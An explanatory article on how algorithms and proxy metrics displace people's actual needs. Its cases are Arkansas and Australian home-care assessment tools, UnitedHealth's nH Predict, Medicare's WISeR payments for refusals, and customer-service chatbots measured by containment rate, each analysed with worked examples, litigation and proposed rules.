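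The procedural win was weak because an agency can repeat the procedure. After the circuit court ruled against it again in May 2018, the department went to the legislature and obtained an emergency rule. The circuit court held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019. Justice Kemp, dissenting, wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the order, as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

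Arkansas then brought in a different assessment, which De Liban describes as technically simpler but still algorithmic. He says that 30% of the people on the programme were found ineligible for any care under it. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, went from 33 hours a week to 24. She had appealed two weeks before the cut and ticked the box asking to keep her hours during the appeal. According to her lawsuit, reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*, she was skipping about one meal a day.

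A similar dispute is under way in Nebraska, where Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities, sued the state in May 2026 over a new assessment system. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026) links InterRAI's tools to major cuts in Arkansas and Washington, D.C. Bessey still wants an objective assessment, and he is asking the court to make the state adopt one that complies with the law.

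### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, Australia's reformed system of home care for older people, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, usually after talking with the person in their living room. An algorithm then assigns the person one of eight classifications for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. When the programme began, these budgets added up to between $10,731 and $78,106 a year, according to Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1–8*. A second algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

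The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains how the classification works. The first layer of the algorithm identifies what the person can and can't do. The second accounts for how well their needs are already being met, for example by a husband who does the cooking. The third is a set of regression equations for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than another's even when both have similar abilities and help.

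The government built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a trial that began in April 2023. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes how experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. This was a better starting point than the American hospital had, because the hospital's model was trained to predict spending, while the Australian algorithm was at least meant to match an expert's opinion of need.

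The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department but did not analyse the model itself. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the scales for incontinence and for depression (at most about 660 people for each), probably because most didn't meet the criteria for using them. Assessors had also largely skipped the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Taylor Fry advised that a classification system meant for funding should run for a while without affecting anyone's funding. It considered the possibility that a human would still make the final decision important to its review, and said that judging whether the system was good enough to do without one was outside its scope.

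### Assessors lose the power to override

The department's May 2025 guidance let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), a news site covering aged care. The manual for 1 November withdrew that permission for ongoing home support. Assessors could still depart from the result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but they were not allowed to move anyone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The software kept its override button, and the department planned to monitor how often assessors used it and to raise any misuse with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts.

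At a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of a decision-maker who couldn't change the decision. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and to confirm that the information in it accurately represented the person. Senators also heard that the government had decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove the override, about a year before the guidance that still offered it.

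Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose an assessor writes that the daughter who does her father's shopping is moving away next month. The note helps with his support plan, but it doesn't affect the plan's funding unless one of the set questions also covers the change. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

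In mid-2026 the department began allowing assessors to reopen and amend completed assessments, which sector experts called a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This lets assessors correct mistakes, but it may also tempt an assessor who is sure that a client belongs in level 5 to change the answers until the software assigns that level. An open override records the assessor's disagreement and the reason for it. If the assessor changes the answers instead, the formula appears in the record to have been right, and the department says it will use such records to refine the algorithm.

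### How much consistency is worth

Greg Pugh, another department official, defended the formula to the senators. Under the old system, he said, people with similar clinical needs received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Around 20% to 25% of packages approved in 2024–25 were at the highest of the four levels, but in some jurisdictions the figure reached 60%. Differences in the age and health of local populations probably don't explain the whole gap. This is better evidence of inconsistency than Arkansas seems to have offered.

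Pugh also pointed to about $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had been getting more than they needed. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the sum at $4.2 billion across 293,000 people, or around $14,000 each. It adds that the old programme did not cap how much a person could carry forward. People may therefore have been saving some of the money for a bad year, and some may have gone unspent because no care worker was available. The surplus is a good reason to limit how much people can carry forward, but a weaker reason to stop assessors from raising someone's classification.

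A formula can also be consistent and still be wrong about nearly everyone. Suppose three people fall into one category and need 20, 30 and 40 hours a week. A formula that gives each of them 30 hours is consistent, and its mean squared error is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. If the budget allows only 24 hours each, the error rises to about 103. Now suppose assessors judge each person individually and are always six hours too high or too low. Two assessors could differ by 12 hours over the same person, which would look bad in an audit, but their mean squared error is only 36.

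More generally, let μ be the average need in a category, σ² the variance of need within it, and h the hours the formula gives. If assessors' errors average out to zero and have variance v, the formula does better when

v > σ² + (h − μ)².

Pugh's figures suggest that v was large. To know whether the formula is an improvement, the department would also need the two terms on the right, which are how much people in a category differ and how far the category's budget is from their average need. (The calculation treats an hour too many as being as bad as an hour too few. For someone who can't reach the toilet alone, it isn't.)

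Open Forum reports that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. It also argues that combining the questionnaire's 11 validated tests compounds their errors, but without a study nobody can tell whether the errors compound or partly cancel. In its talking points for assessors, the department defends the algorithm on the grounds that people with similar characteristics and needs will get the same funding. If the department judges success that way, consistency has itself become the proxy metric, and a classification that is uniformly too low would pass.

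A formula also doesn't remove the differences between assessors, because it relies on the answers they enter. Around 24% of assessments take place by telephone, where an assessor can't watch someone try to get out of a chair. Pugh told the senators that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it", and the department has blamed assessors' entries for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If assessors' entries vary that much, two assessors can still place the same woman at different levels, and neither can now correct the result directly.

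### What the reviews found

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests under the new law and finished 181, of which 24 (13%) had led to a different decision. More than three-quarters of the requests were still open. The 13% is not an error rate for the whole system, because people surprised by their result are the most likely to complain, and some of the frailest will never submit a written request. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports a nearly sixfold rise in requests for review, which is a sign of discontent but doesn't show how many classifications are wrong.

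The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department had cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 in its defence. The Ombudsman answered that this testing predated both the current law and the current version of the tool. The investigators did not check the classifications for clinical accuracy or count how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting assessment delegates, the officials who formally approve the result, substitute their own decision when the algorithm's is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

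The department merely noted that recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and it has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. The opposition introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the override, described in HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026). According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November a Senate committee issued an interim report calling for immediate changes to the law to restore the override. Yesil, a doctor who covered that report in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), points out that an override would not fix the flaws in the software. That is true, but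 assessors who could depart from the result would protect the people they assess while the software is being fixed, and their reasons for departing from it would show where to look for the flaws.

### What people were not told

In Arkansas the formula was hidden, so people learned that their hours were being cut but not which answers had caused the cut. The lawsuits show how much work it took to find out.

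Australia was more open. The eight levels and their budgets are public, and the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm. The Rules omit the regression equations in the third layer, so a family could not use them to work out why a mother was in level 4. An official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. Both can be right, since even a simple equation is opaque to somebody who hasn't seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

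The budget's role is the hardest part to establish in either country. The evidence from Arkansas shows large cuts, but does not show that anyone chose the hours for each category to save money. In Australia, the department planned to use the same trial data to design the classifications and prepare budget costings, and the decision to use an algorithm went through the budget process. Any government has to cost a programme like this, so neither fact proves that officials lowered the classifications to fit a total. But the public leaflet *Support at Home program* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) says that a person's classification is "based on your needs" and will be higher the more care they need. A woman in level 4 can't tell from this whether $29,696 a year is what experts think her care requires or what the government can afford for people like her.

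The department is much clearer about another limit on the same programme. Some people receive only interim funding at first, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025) says they will get a letter explaining that this is 60% of their approved amount. Someone approved for level 5, at $39,697 a year, would start on about $23,800. She is short of money for care, but she knows by how much and that the shortfall is not a judgement of her needs.

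## Insurance cover tied to predicted length of stay

An older woman who breaks her hip often can't go straight home from hospital. She may first spend a few weeks in post-acute care at a skilled nursing facility, where nurses look after the wound and therapists help her walk again. She needs to stay until she can manage safely at home, which means getting to the toilet and up her front steps without a fall that would put her back in hospital.

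Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, covers these stays. Most people eligible for it now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per person to cover at least what traditional Medicare does. The insurer therefore saves money when a patient goes home sooner. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for the average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of care visits at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

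Medicare Advantage insurers control this spending through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's agreement before the patient receives care. An insurer can also stop paying partway through a stay, and the patient then has to leave or pay for the rest herself.

### What nH Predict predicts

naviHealth managed post-acute care for several insurers and used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need it. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold hospitals the cost-based ranking software, bought naviHealth in May 2020. One naviHealth document from before the purchase concerns a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The tool projected 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on the seventeenth day.

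Ending cover on the predicted discharge date can cut off patients who still need to be in hospital, even if the prediction is accurate on average. Suppose five similar patients need 9, 12, 14, 18 and 30 days. A prediction of 16.6 days matches their average exactly, but on day 17 two of them aren't ready to leave, and one needs almost two more weeks. A better model might distinguish some of these patients on admission, but it could not predict on the first day whose wound would become infected on the tenth.

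Earlier patients' stays are also an imperfect record of what they needed. Medicare requires patients to pay part of the cost after 20 days. If some earlier patients went home then because they couldn't afford to stay, a tool that learns from their stays will treat the day they left as the day they recovered.

This matters little if staff use the prediction for planning. A family that expects a stay of about two weeks can install a handrail and arrange for someone to sleep over. The prediction becomes a proxy metric when an insurer judges a stay by how closely its length matches the prediction.

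### What UnitedHealth did with the predictions

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth did judge stays this way. They wrote that the company set performance goals that required staff to keep closely to the algorithm's recommendations. The Senate subcommittee repeats this reporting but does not cite a company document that confirms it.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not decide cover. However, the subcommittee obtained a January 2022 company presentation in which a care coordinator used nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, answered that the slide was wrong if it suggested the tool made decisions about admission. The company also says that only human reviewers can issue a final refusal.

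Even if that reply is true, the predicted date could still be replacing the patient's need. A physician may sign every refusal, but if the staff who prepare the cases have to keep stays near the predicted date, that date determines which cases reach the physician and when. Doctors' review of the cost-based ranking was a similarly weak check.

The rise in refusals is much better documented. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. The company's refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Insurers had to publish only this overall rate, so neither regulators nor patients could have seen the change. The subcommittee found no sign that patients' need for post-acute care had fallen, and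 Medicare's criteria for admission had not become stricter.

These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. They count refusals to admit patients, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cut stays short. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Committee minutes from April 2021 record that reviewers using this model worked faster and refused more often. The minutes attribute the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so some of them may have been correct. Humana, another large insurer, raised its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after holding training sessions for its reviewers. The subcommittee could not establish how much automation Humana used, and the increase may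 not have required any.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In 2023 patients and the families of patients who had died brought a proposed class action in Minnesota. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims depend on a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. This is close to the last condition for need-profile substitution, that nobody tells the affected person. If the plaintiffs are right, the company did more than stay silent, because it told its members that something other than nH Predict would govern their care.

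The court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* interprets the order as a sign that courts may allow scrutiny of how such tools work.

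UnitedHealth has legal defences that could win the case without anyone establishing what nH Predict did. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), it argues that Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the compulsory appeals process, and that they sued the wrong party. In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) scheduled expert evidence for trial through April 2027, but the court has since reset some of the deadlines.

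### Why appeal figures mislead

In 2022 Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused about 3.4 million requests, or 7.4% of the total. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of the refusals, and insurers overturned the vast majority of the ones appealed. Because patients appealed so few, the overturn rate doesn't establish that most refusals were wrong.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests and 130 of those refusals are wrong. Federal inspectors found that same rate, 13%, when they checked a sample of refusals from 2019 against Medicare's rules. Eighty patients appeal and 64 win. A critic can point out that 80% of appeals succeed, and the insurer can answer that it had to reverse only 6.4% of its refusals. Neither figure is close to the 13% error rate. The other 66 wrongly refused patients never appealed, so they don't appear in the appeal figures.

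In general, let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If appeals reach the right answer, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

w = ar + (1 − a)u.

Appeal figures give *a* and *r* but not *u*. In the example, *w* could be anything from 6.4% (if every unappealed refusal was right) to 98.4% (if every one was wrong). The only way to find *u* is to check refusals that nobody appealed, as the inspectors did.

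The number of successful appeals can also become a target. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases similar to ones patients had appealed. Its stated aim, a reasonable one, was to make the correct decision early and avoid decisions that would be overturned. The subcommittee suspected that the company meant to be careful mainly with people likely to complain. If the insurer in the example approved those 64 requests at the start, no appeal against it would succeed, but 66 people would still go without care they were entitled to.

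### WISeR pays companies for refusals

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for treatment first and checked claims afterwards. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a six-year trial of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology company in each state uses AI and clinical staff to review requests for about a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. If a doctor chooses not to submit a request, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

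WISeR doesn't cover nursing home stays, so the metric is no longer a discharge date. The companies earn a share of the spending that their refusals avert. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for a qualifying refusal of a request is

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q.

B is the average amount Medicare spends in that area when a patient has the service. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is there so that a company isn't paid for savings that would have happened anyway. The multiplier *q* is 1, 0.95 or 0.9, depending on the company's quality score. If B is $4,000 and *d* is 10%, a company with a top score earns $900 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

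CMS knows that this could encourage wrongful refusals, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against them. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company earns only one payment per patient for a given service, pays for reviewing resubmissions, and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

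These are real protections, but the one that takes back the payment works only when somebody challenges the refusal. If *p* is the chance that a challenge reverses a wrongful refusal, the company can expect to earn $900 × (1 − p) from the refusal, less the cost of handling the challenge. At *p* = 0.5 that is $450, still more than the company would earn by approving the request. Doctors probably challenge refusals more often than Medicare Advantage patients do, because doctors lose income too, but each challenge takes staff time.

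The quality score is a weaker check. Falling from the best score to the worst cuts each payment by 10%, which a company could make up with about 11% more paid refusals. The exemption for reliable doctors has a similar problem. A doctor becomes exempt from review after submitting at least ten requests and having 90% of them approved, but the company decides which requests to approve and earns nothing from an exempt doctor.

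### The first months of WISeR

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS in January for its contracts with the companies, any tests of their software and any audits. In March, EFF sued for these records (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). CMS has since released about 1,800 pages.

EFF found in the records that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within three days. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Companies can refuse requests because of incomplete paperwork, and doctors can resubmit them, so 20,000 refusals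 does not mean that 20,000 patients went without treatment.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the second release of records in October. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes letters from this release in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

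WISeR is more open than nH Predict was, because anyone can read the payment formula, but a patient is still unlikely to come across it. CMS requires refusal letters to explain the decision and how to challenge it, but they need not mention that the company earns money by refusing. In late February CMS learned that Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no decision letters. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they had not affected its clinical reviews.

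Congress could still end the trial. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress first. In July the Senate declined, 46–50, to take up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding for WISeR, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

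### Whether refusing wasteful care serves patients

CMS argues that WISeR protects patients as well as public money, because some of the care it refuses would do them no good. The premise is sound. Yaver (2026), a strong critic of WISeR, acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* the argument that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too much. Traditional Medicare spends $143 per person on skin substitutes in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Price differences explain part of the gap, but Oklahomans also receive more of the treatment, and their wounds are unlikely to be so much worse. When a refusal spares a patient surgery for a useless spinal implant, it earns the company money and is also the best outcome for her, so there is no substitution.

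Less post-acute care isn't always worse for patients. The Senate report cites studies, including one of hip fracture patients, in which people on Medicare Advantage received less of it than people on traditional Medicare and did as well or better. But most such studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose, so they can't show that the later cuts were harmless.

The argument is weaker for the patients whose requests are sound. Suppose 25 of 100 requests are for useless procedures. The company refuses 20 of those, which spares the patients a pointless procedure, but it also refuses 5 of the 75 sound requests, and those patients lose a useful one. If nobody challenges the refusals, the company earns the same $900 for each. The remaining 70 patients with sound requests get the treatment they need, but only after waiting for permission. In a survey of 16 Washington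 hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish. If each of the 70 waits an extra two weeks, that adds up to 140 weeks of delay, much of it in pain, because many of the procedures treat pain.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many refusals are wrong and what happens to the people who wait. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). CMS could answer much of the question by having clinicians with no stake in the savings check a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones, and by following the patients for several months.

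## Customer-service bots judged by how few people reach staff

An insurer that refuses to cover a treatment has to record the refusal, so an inspector can check it later, but a customer who gives up on a chatbot usually leaves only a closed conversation. Suppose a phone company charges a woman $60 twice for the same month. The company meets her need when the second $60 is back in her account. If she closes the chat after three useless answers, she is still $60 short, but the company's records may show a contact that ended without using staff time.

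Companies often judge support bots by the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff. Customers want their problems resolved. Containment and resolution can rise together, which saves companies money and customers time.

### How a bot decides whether to hand over

A support bot first has to work out what the customer wants, which engineers call intent detection. Older bots choose from a fixed list of intents, such as "track an order" or "dispute a charge". A model gives each intent a probability, and if the highest one exceeds a threshold, the bot sends the matching answer. Newer bots use a large language model, which can handle messages that fit no listed intent, search the company's help pages and write its own reply. Some can also take actions such as resetting a password or refunding a small sum.

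The company also decides when the bot escalates (hands the customer to staff), which might be when she asks for a person, when two answers have failed, or when she mentions fraud. These settings can matter as much as the quality of the model. If the bot has a 40% chance of solving a problem and staff have a 93% chance, a system tuned to resolution would hand the customer over. A system tuned to containment would keep her, because even a bad answer might end the contact without involving staff. Hiding the phone number and asking her to rephrase the question again also raise containment.

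The vendor's contract can add to this pressure. When Salesforce launched its Agentforce bots in 2024, it charged $2 per conversation, whatever the result. Whether paying per resolution is better for customers depends on what counts as a resolution. Intercom launched its Fin bot in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, and it counted a contact as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for anything more. Under that definition, the contact from the woman who gave up on her $60 could count as resolved.

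### A thousand contacts

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that a dashboard that counts only containment, meaning chats that end without reaching staff, does not distinguish a customer who got her answer from one who gave up.

A hypothetical company handles 1,000 contacts a month. Its bot contains 700 of them and solves 450 of those, while staff solve 280 of the other 300. Together they solve 730, or 73%. The company then makes staff harder to reach, perhaps by moving the "speak to an agent" button off the first screen. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company instead leaves the button where it is and improves the bot so that it solves 100 problems that used to need staff.

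| | Before | Staff harder to reach | Better bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained contacts | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Contained and solved | 450 | 460 | 550 |
| Contacts reaching staff | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Solved by staff | 280 | 186 | 186 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Resolution rate | 73% | 64.6% | 73.6% |

Improving the bot and hiding the button for reaching staff both raise containment by ten points. The better bot helps slightly more customers, but hiding the button leaves 84 more with an unsolved problem, because the bot solves 10 more problems while staff solve 94 fewer.

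In general, if *c* is the containment rate, *b* the share of contained contacts that the bot solves and *s* the share that staff solve of the contacts they receive, the resolution rate is

R = cb + (1 − c)s.

The company knows *c* exactly and probably has a fair idea of *s*, because staff keep notes. It may not know *b* at all. With 800 contacts contained and 186 solved by staff, the true resolution rate could be anywhere from 18.6% to 98.6%. Insurers' appeal figures left a similar gap. A company can estimate *b* by following up a sample of closed contacts.

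A sensible manager might still hide the button to save money. If each contact with staff costs $8, the change saves $800 a month, or about $9.50 for each additional customer left without a solution. The company's cost per solved problem also falls, because spending drops by a larger percentage than the number of solutions. But if each of those 84 customers had $60 at stake, they lose $5,040 in total, and in a billing dispute the company keeps that money.

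The vendor's contract may also reward hiding the button. Doing so earns the vendor an extra $99 a month if every contained contact counts as a resolution at $0.99, but only $9.90 if the bot must actually solve the problem.

The 84 customers won't be a random selection, either. Brinsa observes that somebody with time to spare keeps trying, while somebody disputing a refund during a lunch break gives up. A company can cause this without intending to, just by treating fewer contacts with staff as proof that the bot works.

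A bot can also contain a contact by giving a wrong answer that the customer believes. Reporters found New York City's chatbot for businesses telling them to break the law, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani named it among the things to cut when he discussed the city's budget gap in January 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A shopkeeper who received such advice might well have left satisfied, and a survey at the end of the chat would not have revealed the error. A company that relies on such surveys can therefore overestimate *b*.

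### Which problems bots solve

In 2023, the research firm Gartner found that customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17% of the time. Brinsa takes these figures from the city's case for a new rule on customer service. A cancellation follows a fixed procedure, while a dispute needs somebody to decide who is right and have the authority to give money back.

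An overall average hides this difference. If four-fifths of a company's contacts were returns and one-fifth were billing disputes, Gartner's rates would give a resolution rate of about 50%. A manager who saw only that figure might think the bot was mediocre at everything, when it was failing to resolve the problem for five in six people disputing a charge.

The 2023 figures are old for this field. Most chatbots then followed scripts, and today's models are much better at understanding a complaint. That should help most where the difficulty was working out what the customer meant. It will help less if the company doesn't let the bot issue refunds, which is probably a bigger obstacle for the woman with the double charge than the model itself.

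Newer evidence is mixed. The survey company Qualtrics reported in October 2025 that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it, almost four times the failure rate for AI use in general. The survey covered more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Roughly four in five users did get some benefit, though that doesn't mean their problems were solved.

The best field evidence that AI helps customers comes from a company that used it to assist staff. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a software company as it gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. Customers were also more polite to them and asked for a manager less often. These customers were already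 talking to a person, so the gain did not come from containment. The study doesn't measure how well a bot would do alone, but it weakens the claim that a company has to keep people away from staff to save money with AI.

### Commonwealth Bank reverses 45 job cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a bot to answer phone calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank dropped the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided it didn't need the jobs.

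The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot may answer 2,000 calls a week that staff used to take, while total demand grows by more than that. Some of the growth may come from customers ringing back because the bot didn't help, but neither side published the figures that would settle it. The dispute was about jobs and workload, so it revealed very little about what happened to the callers. They did have an advantage over most customers of a failing bot, because the staff who answered the phones could see that the work had not gone away and had a union to say so.

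### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending a customer through unhelpful menus and answers. Gold (2026) reports in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that the city could be the first place in the country with such a protection. The department relied partly on research by an advocacy group and a Columbia Law School centre, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

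The city's consumer law already bans "deceptive or unconscionable" trade practices, but WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the department currently can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking on it. One sign of an unconscionable practice is a gross disparity between what a customer pays and the value she receives. The department argues that bad customer service can create such a disparity, since a defective product is worth much less to a customer who can't get a refund.

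The draft starts with disclosure. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a business would commit a deceptive practice if it failed to tell customers clearly, at the start, that they were not dealing with a human representative. The woman with the double charge would then know that she is talking to a machine, but not that the company counts the conversation as a success if she gives up. She would need to know that to recognise a substitution.

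Brinsa describes other parts of the draft that deal with the service itself. A business that promises customer service could not repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong information. It would also have to let customers leave the automated system. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue for a person, with an estimated wait. If no one is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address, or a message with a stated callback time.

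If a business offers customers no way to reach a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, but the business can try to rebut this by showing that it complies. A shop whose bot reliably solved every problem might succeed. The burden of proof falls on the company, which holds the records, so the customer doesn't have to prove that she was stuck.

One anonymous New Yorker's comment on the proposal shows why the alternatives matter. The writer would rather sit in a hot car in standstill traffic for three hours than return a missed call from the pharmacy, because leaving a message takes more than four minutes of shouting at the phone system. This customer needed to get a prescription filled and asked only for voicemail. A rule requiring a live conversation every time would not have helped with that.

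*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. It would therefore cover old phone menus. A California bill, AB 1609, is narrower. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it deals with large private businesses and defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". The customer with the double charge is just as stuck in an old phone menu, so New York's definition fits the problem better.

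Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. How strongly the fines deter a company depends on what counts as one violation. In the 1,000-contact example, hiding the button saved $800 a month, so a single $525 fine would be less than the first month's saving. If each of the 84 additional stranded customers counted as a separate violation, the fines would total $288,575.

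The draft also contains a general provision that using a technology is no defence to breaking any law the department enforces. A company could not excuse a false promise about refunds by blaming the chatbot that made it.

### What the yearly counts catch and miss

Businesses would have to compile figures on their automated systems at least once a year. Brinsa singles out the number of interactions resolved without a transfer to a person and the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

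The first count is a better measure than containment only if the business checks whether the bot solved the customer's problem. A contract priced per resolution may encourage the business to count every closed chat as resolved. The company in the example could then report 800 resolutions when its bot had solved 460 problems.

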